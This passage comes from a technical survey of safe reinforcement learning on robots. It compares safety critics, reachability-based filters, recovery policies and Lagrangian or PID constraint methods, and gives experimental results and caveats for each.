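where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training raises while the average score is above the threshold and lowers while it is below. The penalty gradually makes the policy more careful, but nothing checks a single command before the motors carry it out. The starting weight also matters a great deal. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned it separately for each task, and the best values ranged from 10 to 5,000.

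Srinivasan and colleagues combined the penalty with a filter in SQRL. At each step, the robot draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those that score above the threshold, and picks among the rest in proportion to how likely the policy was to choose them. If every candidate scores too high, it takes the one with the lowest score. The default settings, a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, give six steps of warning.

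The robot first learns an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. There it picks actions that score just below the threshold, because the critic learns the most from them about where danger begins. It then learns the real task with the trained critic screening its actions.

All of the SQRL experiments ran in simulation. A simulated Minitaur, the quadruped that Haarnoja and colleagues had trained on hardware, first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. In the second phase it fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as with the same algorithm without the critic. In a task of crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. A simulated hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method tested, but the version without a critic rotated the cube better.

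The threshold affects which risks the robot takes. With a threshold of 0.2, the simulated agent crossed the bridge, but with 0.05 it took the long way round the lava.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy SQRL tries stays below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is exactly right and that the first phase covered every state and action the robot meets later. Their implementation also departs from the theory by computing the critic's training targets from the unfiltered policy, because the critic rejected most safe actions at the start of training.

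### Overestimating risk on purpose

A filter can make a critic's mistakes worse. Suppose that 100 candidate actions all have a true score of 0.2, that the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the filter passes actions scoring below 0.05. Each candidate has a 7% chance of passing, so at least one almost certainly will, because the critic underestimates its risk. Errors for similar actions are usually correlated, which weakens the effect, but the filter still tends to pass actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

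Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter this by training the critic to overestimate. They add a term to the usual prediction error, so that the network minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q_{\text{risk}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_{\text{risk}}]\right) + \text{prediction error}$$

The algorithm lowers the critic's danger scores for recorded actions and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose. These effects cancel for actions that are equally common in both groups, so their scores depend on the recorded outcomes. An action that the policy would often choose but the robot has rarely tried gets an inflated score. The robot samples up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest score. The algorithm also limits how much the policy can change in each update, so that the critic's data stay relevant.

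Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: two that involve navigating around traps, two that involve pushing a block with a robot arm, and one that involves walking with a Laikago quadruped, which started from a controller that could already stand. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches and usually earned as much reward. Failures still occurred when the researchers set the permitted rate to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. They note that without prior data the robot has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything.

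Their theorem bounds the chance of failure after each policy update, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. It includes the term

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ limits the size of the update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. With the illustrative values $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, this term is 14, and a bound of 14 on a probability rules nothing out. The critic's overestimate is subtracted from the bound, but here it would have to average about 0.14 just to cancel the term. In addition, as *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out, this kind of training makes the critic conservative only on average, so it can still underestimate the risk in a particular state.

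### Where the examples of failure come from

A critic trained only on successful runs gets $c = 0$ at every step and will score everything as safe, so the training data must include violations, ideally of many kinds. Thananjeyan and colleagues started their surgical robot from different positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Of the 6,000 steps they recorded, 649 involved a violation. For a simulated task in which a gripper lifts one block without toppling others, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps involved a violation.

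In that simulated task, training the critic beforehand on 1,000 steps of data worked almost as well as using 20,000. At the same rate, 1,000 steps would include about 18 violations. Performance dropped sharply with less data, and it was much worse when the critic learned only during the task.

The surgical robot's camera images were harder to learn from than the positions available in simulation. Its violations happened mostly while the critic's score was still below the threshold, whereas in most of the simulated tasks the score had already crossed it. Deliberate low-speed collisions are acceptable on a robot that moves its tool by millimetres. For a heavy walking robot, eighteen falls would be more than the quadruped in *Gait in Eight* had in its best full training run.

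### Learning whether escape is still possible

The critics so far estimate how likely the robot's current policy is to fail. Reachability analysis asks whether the robot could still avoid failure if it responded as well as possible. It starts from a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative when the robot has failed and positive otherwise. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will reach under its best response:

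$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. If $V(s)$ is negative, no action can prevent the failure. For the cart, with the distance to the wall as its margin, $V$ is the control barrier function from the earlier example, but an algorithm can compute it without anyone deriving the formula.

The approach predates deep learning critics. Kushwaha and colleagues cite 2012 work in which Gillula and Tomlin used it to keep a quadrotor within altitude limits while it learned. Exact computation requires a known model and a small number of state variables, so newer methods train a neural network to approximate $V$ using a discounted version of the rule.

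In theory, the safe threshold for $V$ is always zero, while the threshold for a probability-based critic has to be chosen. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* compared learned critics with the exact safe set of a system that, like the cart, is controlled by setting its acceleration. SQRL's critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

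### Predicting spills from camera images

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies reachability to failures that are easy to see but hard to model. The method first trains a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how each action will change it. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states count as failures. The algorithm then trains inside the world model to learn $V$ and a safety policy that maximises it, so this stage causes no further failures on the robot. During use, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If that state's value is below a threshold, the safety policy chooses the action instead.

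In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The researchers also trained an SQRL critic in the same world model and ran each method from 50 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Red block fell | Task not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
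| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The safety advantage over the stricter SQRL filter is a single run out of 50, too little to mean much. The difference in finished tasks is much larger. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative when the blocks began to tip, 14 steps before they had fallen. But the filter needed a hand-chosen threshold, 0.4 in this test and 0.3 on hardware, although in theory it should be zero.

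In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data included 1,000 recorded attempts with random actions, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. To get a policy that reliably made mistakes, the researchers trained one on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With the seal removed, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% over 15 runs per method, which matches a drop from 11 runs to 4. Most of the remaining spills were small. When the same filter supervised a policy that already lifted the bag well, it did not interfere.

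This is evidence that a critic can prevent a failure nobody could write down as a formula, although 15 runs are few. The policies the filter protected had also finished training, and a policy that is still exploring will try stranger actions and take the robot further from the recorded data.

### What the world model has never seen

Missing data can make a filter either too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model of a simulated car only on straight driving and left turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. A filter can be too permissive when the data lack a kind of failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into an obstacle it never entered in training. The world model predicts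 that the car will jump to a safe place on the other side, so the filter does not intervene.

The UNISafe method treats unfamiliarity as a danger in itself. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, so the filter counts an action as a failure if the predictions differ by more than a set limit. The researchers set this limit using recorded runs kept out of training, so that familiar movements rarely exceed it. This controls false alarms but gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar dangers the filter will miss.

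The limit has to be accurate. In a simulated driving task where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. When the researchers loosened the limit by 0.3, it recognised only 43%.

They also tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with the original latent safety filter, and 20% with UNISafe. It failed in 33% with a critic trained to be conservative, using the kind of objective that Bharadhwaj and colleagues built on. That critic learned only from recorded data, however, whereas Conservative Safety Critics keep learning from new attempts. The arm was slower with UNISafe, which overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the original filter. With UNISafe, 8% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 1% for the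 original.

A real Franka arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 720 attempts, including 90 failures. The researchers then replayed 50 command sequences that had brought the tower down, this time with a filter running. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

Both of these filters learn a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change it at runtime by supplying an image of what the robot must avoid. During training, any image in the world model's dataset can serve as the forbidden one, so a new constraint doesn't require training a new filter. The predictions still come from the world model, so their accuracy is limited by its data.

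Seo and colleagues do not claim that their filter prevents every failure. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or changes what the cameras see. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. The researchers suggest improving the world model by rewarding a robot for exploring where the networks disagree, but leave doing so safely to future work.

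## Can a second policy bring the robot back from danger?

A safety critic can flag an action as dangerous, but the robot then needs a safer one. SQRL (Srinivasan and colleagues) picks another candidate action from the same policy. If that policy has only been trained to drive forward, all of its candidates near a wall may be forward movements. Recovery methods instead add a second policy, learned or designed only to return the robot to safety. They have reduced accidents on real robots, and one quadruped learned three skills with only four falls in more than an hour and a half. But they work only if they detect the danger while the robot can still return to safety.

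### Learning to undo a task

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) treated an action as safe if the robot could undo it. In simulation, they jointly trained a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to bring the robot back to where episodes begin. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the reset policy's value function is the probability that a reset will succeed. The algorithm checks this probability before each forward action. If it is too low, the reset policy takes over at once, which the researchers call an early abort.

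In one task, a simulated running robot could fall off a cliff, and it stayed at the bottom until someone reset it. The method needed about a tenth as many of these manual resets as ordinary training and reached a higher final reward. In another task, the robot pushed a puck that could slide out of reach. There the method halved the manual resets but learned somewhat more slowly.

A robot in danger often doesn't need to go all the way back to its starting state. If it sways while carrying a cup across a room, for example, it only has to steady itself. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore designed Recovery RL to return the robot to a nearby safe state.

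### How Recovery RL works

Training begins with recorded violations, such as those of the surgical robot in the previous section. The algorithm trains the safety critic on these data, and trains the recovery policy to choose actions to which the critic gives low scores. The task policy then starts learning on the robot, with reward as its only objective. At each step it proposes an action $a_t^{\text{task}}$, and the robot carries out

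$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_t^{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy's action and $\varepsilon$ is the risk threshold. Control returns to the task policy as soon as one of its proposals scores below the threshold.

The critic and the recovery policy keep learning from the robot's experience. Because this experience comes from both policies acting together, the critic estimates the chance of a violation when the recovery policy is available to step in. If the recovery policy improves, these estimates fall and the task policy can explore more widely.

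When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL records the step differently for the task policy and the critic. Suppose a cart's task policy proposes accelerating towards a wall, and the recovery policy brakes instead. The critic's data contain the braking itself, while the task policy's data pair the proposed acceleration with the result of the braking. The task policy then learns that proposing to accelerate there gets it no closer to its goal, as if the recovery policy were part of the environment. If the algorithm stored only the braking, the task policy would learn what braking does but not what follows from its own proposal, and it might keep proposing to accelerate.

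Thananjeyan and colleagues removed these components one at a time in the simulated task of lifting a block without toppling others. Without relabelling, the arm rarely completed the task. Stopping later updates to the critic and recovery policy hurt results much less than skipping the training on recorded violations, so most of the useful knowledge about danger came from the recorded data.

They also compared two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network that outputs the action with the lowest score. The model-based kind learns to predict the robot's motion and plans a sequence of actions with low total risk. The planner did much better in the block-lifting tasks, and they suggest that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

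### Collisions on the surgical robot

The hardware test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms and imprecise control. The robot had to bring the tip of its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method three times and divided the number of successes by the number of violations. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method, though the number of collisions can't be determined from the ratio alone.

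On the robot, Recovery RL was compared with only two alternatives, learning without constraints and a policy with a Lagrange multiplier on the critic's score. In simulation, it had been compared with five earlier safe methods. The robot also used only the model-free recovery policy. In a second test, in which the tool had to stay out of an invisible zone, Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than either alternative.

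The supplement breaks down the remaining violations by whether the recovery policy was already in control:

| Task | Recovery already active, model-free | Recovery already active, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block (simulated) | 95% | 98% |
| Maze (simulated) | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images (simulated) | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm (simulated) | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

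In most of the simulated tasks, the critic raised the alarm but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation, sometimes because the alarm came too late for any policy to help. On the surgical robot, the critic raised no alarm before any of the violations, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented them.

Based on their simulated results, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could be used to call a person when a good recovery policy is hard to learn. That would not have helped the surgical robot either.

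### A quadruped that catches itself

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, replaced the learned critic with limits on the robot's posture and motion. On a Unitree A1, which weighs 12.7 kg, the recovery policy takes over if any of these limits is exceeded:

- The body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- It leans more than 15 degrees in any direction.
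- It moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- It rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The researchers call the states beyond these limits the safety trigger set. They based it on the capture point, the spot where a moving robot must place a foot to stop. In the simplest model of walking, this point lies $v\sqrt{h/g}$ from the body, where $v$ is the body's speed, $h$ its height and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 25 cm and a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, the distance is 8 cm, within the 10 cm they allowed for the A1. They then adjusted the limits on the real robot while it followed a random policy.

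Yang and colleagues have a stricter rule than Recovery RL for handing control back to the learning policy. They use a simplified model of the robot's motion to predict what the learning policy would do over the next few steps, and the recovery policy keeps control until the predicted path stays out of the trigger set. Without this rule, a robot at the edge of the trigger set could switch back and forth between the two policies, because the learning policy would push it back into the set as soon as it regained control.

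They tested these choices in simulation with a larger quadruped that had to walk like a model on a catwalk, with its left and right feet close together. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Rule | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Look-ahead of 0.16 s | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Look-ahead of 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
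| Look-ahead of 0.16 s, speed limits halved | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

A longer look-ahead prevented falls and reduced reward only slightly. Halving the limits on sideways and rolling speed also prevented some falls, but the recovery policy was in control so often that the robot learned much less. Recovery RL used its recovery policy most and still had the most falls. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its critic, which they had trained on a policy that caused as many violations as possible.

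The look-ahead took too much computing to use on the real A1, where each recovery lasted one second. A hand-designed controller, tuned in simulation, rescued the real robot better than a learned network, possibly because it had fewer parameters that could be wrong for the hardware.

| Skill | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
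| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than usual |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | 4 | Up to four jumps in a row |

The three times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115. Four falls in 102 minutes is one every 25 minutes, compared with one every 33 seconds for the fastest policy in *Gait in Eight*. But the A1 had an easier problem, because its policy chose only settings such as stepping frequency and foot placement, which a conventional controller turned into motor torques. The two-leg policy had also learned in simulation first.

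*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports that the recovery policy's share of control steps fell from 20% to almost zero while the robot learned to walk efficiently. In two-leg balancing, the hardest task, it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%. The low number of falls in that task mostly reflects how well the hand-designed recovery controller kept the robot from falling.

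The only direct hardware comparison between Yang and colleagues' method and Recovery RL covers the first batch of catwalk training, about 4,000 steps. Neither method let the robot fall, but Yang and colleagues' recovery policy acted on 6.8% of the steps and Recovery RL's on 75.6%. At Recovery RL's rate, the task policy controls the robot only about a quarter of the time, so learning would take far longer. The other methods that Yang and colleagues had tested in simulation could not complete ten attempts on the robot without a fall.

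### Fine-tuning a small part of the policy

If a robot arrives with a policy trained in simulation, the recovery policy has to protect it only while that policy adapts. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, fine-tuned policies for trotting and jumping on a Unitree Go2 quadruped. They froze the weights learned in simulation, $W_0$, and added a small correction to each layer of the network:

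$$h = W_0\,x + B A\,x$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ its output before the final nonlinear step. The matrix $A$ has a single row and $B$ a single column, so their product has rank 1 and can change the output in only one direction. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but its rank-1 correction has only 512 numbers to learn. Since $B$ starts at zero, the robot begins with the policy from simulation.

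The recovery policy learned in simulation to return the robot to a steady stand from many positions, under varying mass, friction and pushes. It takes over when the robot's tilt exceeds limits set by hand. Because it doesn't depend on the task, the same recovery policy can be used for both trotting and jumping.

Daneshmand and colleagues counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations during fine-tuning, averaged over four runs:

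| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 correction, with recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

The recovery policy alone roughly halved the failures in trotting and cut them by three quarters in jumping. Restricting the update removed most of the remaining failures, perhaps because a smaller update leaves the policy closer to one that already works. The experiment doesn't include the rank-1 correction without a recovery policy, so it can't fully separate the two effects. The paper gives 27 instead of 17.5 at one point in its text, and it doesn't make clear whether the counts come from the real robot.

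The headline figure of 46.5% less fine-tuning time also needs care. It matches the average of a 38% saving for trotting and a 55% saving for jumping, both measured when moving a policy from one simulator to another. On the real Go2, the researchers compared methods only on the jump. In 60 minutes, the rank-1 correction raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while fine-tuning all the weights with the same protection levelled off near −15. This is good evidence that the rank-1 correction learns faster on hardware, but it comes from one task on flat ground.

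### States with no way back

A recovery policy can't help once no action can prevent the failure, for example when a cart is too close to a wall to stop. A quadruped in mid-jump has no ground to push against, so it can't change its body's trajectory until a foot lands.

A robot can't easily tell whether it has reached a state it can't recover from, because another policy might succeed where its recovery policy failed. As an approximation, Eysenbach and colleagues declared a state irreversible after a fixed number of failed resets and then called for a manual reset. Allowing more failed resets means fewer calls for help, but the robot spends more time stuck and learning nothing.

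Methods that return the robot to a resting state assume that this state is safe and within reach. This suits a quadruped, which can usually stop and stand. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, instead falls back on a cautious policy that already does the task. Either way, it has to work from the states the robot reaches while exploring, which may differ from those in which designers tested the fallback.

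A recovery policy can also fail from a state that a different recovery policy could have handled. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) used recovery policies in three simulated locomotion tasks. On the four-legged Ant, 8.7% of rescue attempts ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions. They had trained the Ant's recovery policy with a strong penalty on large motor commands, which limited how strongly it could correct the robot's motion.

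Switching controllers can also cause a fall. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, 9.5% of attempts at pacing, in which the legs on each side move together, ended in a fall, compared with 2.5% for the catwalk. The recovery policy used a different gait, and the sudden change made the robot wobble.

### Late and missed alarms

Recovery has to begin while the recovery policy can still succeed, so a weaker policy may need to take over earlier. Switching earlier leaves more room for error but takes time away from learning, as Yang and colleagues found with stricter limits.

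The surgical robot collided for a different reason, which is that its critic never flagged the danger. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this by also switching to the recovery policy when the critic's uncertainty is high. The critic outputs a risk score and an estimate of how much evidence supports it, and training penalises predictions that are both confident and wrong. One network produces both outputs in a single calculation, whereas Seo and colleagues' UNISafe measures disagreement among a group of networks.

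They tested it on a Franka arm that had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. The recovery policy learned beforehand from 200 demonstrations, in which a person steered the arm back from near-failures. It didn't learn further on the robot, because trying out recoveries next to a failure could itself cause damage. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions:

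| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery on high risk, ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery on high risk, SEVI's critic | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery on high risk or high uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last two methods used the same kind of critic and the same recovery policy, so the difference between 32 and 15 comes from acting on uncertainty. The rule also helped the robot learn the task. However, these results cover one task, and the robot still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes.

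The critic remained weakest in new conditions. It flagged 82% of the attempts that became unsafe with the original layout, compared with 57% with distracting objects or rearranged cables. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee, and that early in training the robot can switch repeatedly between the two policies when it is close to failing.

Predicting further ahead may also help. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), which trains real robots on manipulation tasks, estimates risk by predicting future steps with a world model, whereas Recovery RL uses a single score from its critic. The world model can help detect danger only as far ahead as its predictions stay accurate.

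### Relying on being rescued

Relabelling teaches the task policy what happens when it proposes a dangerous action while a recovery policy can intervene. Suppose the cart's goal is to stop just in front of the wall. Its task policy could propose full speed all the way, let the recovery policy brake, and still collect its reward. The data would contain no evidence against driving at the wall, and the cart would crash if someone removed the recovery policy.

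Yang and colleagues discourage the learning policy from relying on the recovery policy by subtracting 1 from the reward at every step on which the recovery policy acts. With this penalty, rescues almost disappeared in efficient walking, but they still took up two thirds of the steps in two-leg balancing. AutoSERL's drawer-opening policy also came to depend on corrections.

Daneshmand and colleagues, in the SafeExplorer paper, derive a limit on how much return a policy can lose when it acts alone:

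$$\left|J - J^{\text{mix}}\right| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta$$

Here $J$ and $J^{\text{mix}}$ are the policy's expected returns without and with the recovery policy, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The last factor, $\beta$, is the discounted share of time that the policy would spend outside the safe region without the recovery policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1%. Nobody can measure $\beta$ while training with the recovery policy, because it takes over whenever the robot leaves the safe region.

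SafeExplorer tries to make the policy less dependent on the recovery policy. It gradually widens the region in which the policy acts alone, and it trains the policy to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful rescues. On the Ant, where rescues often failed, copying raised the final reward by about 2,500, and SafeExplorer reached the researchers' target of 2,250 in all ten runs. None of the five comparison methods reached the target in any run. Across the three simulated robots, SafeExplorer reduced falls during training by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without protection. These figures exclude the earlier training of the recovery policies.

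SafeExplorer also changes which data the policy learns from, because PPO assumes that the policy being trained chose every action in its latest data. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that relabelled rescues bias PPO's updates, although they suit the algorithm in Recovery RL, which can learn from actions that other policies took. SafeExplorer therefore updates the policy's choices only from steps when that policy was in control, but still counts how each rescue turned out. The researchers assume that the recovery policy stays on when the robot is put to work, even after this training.

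## Why does constrained policy optimization break its constraints during training?

Constrained policy optimization builds the safety limit into training as the budget of a CMDP. In simulation, many of these methods end training close to the budget but run many policies that exceed it along the way. Some methods raise the penalty on cost only after the robot has gone over budget. Others predict the cost of the next policy before running it, but the guarantees on those predictions are too loose to rule out a violation.

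### Putting a price on cost

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the budget. The Lagrangian method combines them into one quantity:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses $\lambda \ge 0$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit.

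In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two sides. It improves the policy for the current multiplier, measures the cost and then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)\right)$$

Here $k$ counts the updates and $\eta$ is the step size. The method works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, which helps explain its popularity.

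The weakness is that the multiplier adjusts slowly. Suppose the budget is 25, the current cost is 45, the step size is 0.02 and the multiplier starts at 0. Each update raises the multiplier by 0.02 × (45 − 25) = 0.4. If the policy starts to avoid cost only when the multiplier reaches 4, the robot stays over budget for ten updates. With 20 episodes of 20 seconds per update, it spends more than an hour moving under policies that break the constraint.

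Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, call this "delayed constraint correction". A larger step size for the multiplier would shorten the delay, but the convergence proofs assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

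Starting with a high multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple simulated tasks. The policies stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. The right multiplier also changes as the robot learns. In another of their simulations, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its constraint cost then jumped, because running needed a higher multiplier than the slower gait.

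The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designers multiply every reward by 10, the multiplier in the example has to reach 40, which takes a hundred updates instead of ten. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Learning was then almost identical when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

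### Why the cost oscillates

Reaching the right multiplier doesn't end the violations. Suppose that the multiplier in the example has just reached 4 while the cost is still 45. From then on, each update lowers the cost by 2 for every unit the multiplier is above 4, and raises it by 2 for every unit below. This invented model gives the following values:

| Updates since the multiplier reached 4 | Multiplier | Cost (budget 25) |
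|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 45 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 22 |
| 15 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 23 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 31 | 3.9 | 45 |

The multiplier rises as long as the cost is over its budget of 25, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to 25. By then it is much too high, and the cost falls to 5. The multiplier then drops below 4 before the cost is back up to 25, so the cost climbs to 45 and the cycle repeats.

Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier is an integral controller because the algorithm adds up all past excesses, and a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind what it controls. The joint controllers described earlier avoid this lag by responding to the current error and its rate of change, which the ordinary multiplier update does not use.

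In the table's example, the cost averages about 25 over a full cycle, although half of the policies exceed the budget. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) explains that the standard theory guarantees convergence only in this average sense. The average behaviour over training converges, but the last policy may not. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated walker had to keep its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

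ReLOAD replaces each gradient, the direction in which the algorithm changes the policy or the multiplier, with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the cost was 24 over budget at the last update and is 20 over now, the algorithm updates the multiplier as if the excess were 2 × 20 − 24 = 16, so the multiplier rises more slowly while the cost is still falling. This amounts to adding a term to the multiplier that depends on the current excess. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that changing the gradient for only the policy or only the multiplier is not always enough, so ReLOAD changes both. Their theorem applies to the final policy and does not limit the cost of earlier ones.

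### Reacting to the present cost

Stooke and colleagues added the two missing terms, which turn the multiplier into a full PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the budget, $I$ is the running sum of excesses, kept at or above zero, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method.

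In the first example, with a constant excess of 20 and $K_I = 0.02$, a proportional gain of $K_P = 0.1$ immediately adds 2 to the multiplier, which then reaches 4 in five updates instead of ten. The proportional term disappears as soon as the cost returns to the budget, which damps the oscillation. With this gain in the model behind the table, the cost reaches 25 within six updates, falls no lower than about 19 and next peaks at about 26 instead of 45. The policies that run before the cost returns to the budget still break the constraint.

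The researchers tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and touching a hazard adds to the cost. When a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons, its cost oscillated with the ordinary method. The proportional term damped the oscillation at cost limits between 50 and 200. A much larger $K_I$ also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a person watching a robot more time to step in.

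Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control is too sensitive to its gains, and that gains tuned for one task rarely work on another. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything that changes the cost unexpectedly, including noise and learning, as a single disturbance. A component called an observer estimates this disturbance from the cost's recent changes, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. They prove that the PID rule is a special case of theirs.

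ADRC also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the budget:

$$r(t) = d + (J_0 - d)\,(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

This version assumes that the cost $J_0$ is steady at the start, and $c_r$ sets how fast the target tightens. Suppose $c_r = 0.1$, one of the tested values, and $t$ counts updates. With a cost of 45 and a budget of 25, the target is still 40 after 10 updates, 33 after 20 and 26 after 50. ADRC therefore allows early violations by design to avoid larger swings later. That is reasonable in a simulator but hard to accept on a robot, because each violation could damage it.

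In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with PPO, the share of training episodes over the cost limit was:

| Task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Car, driving in a circle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Racing car, reaching goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racing car, pushing an object | 58% | 71% | 47% |

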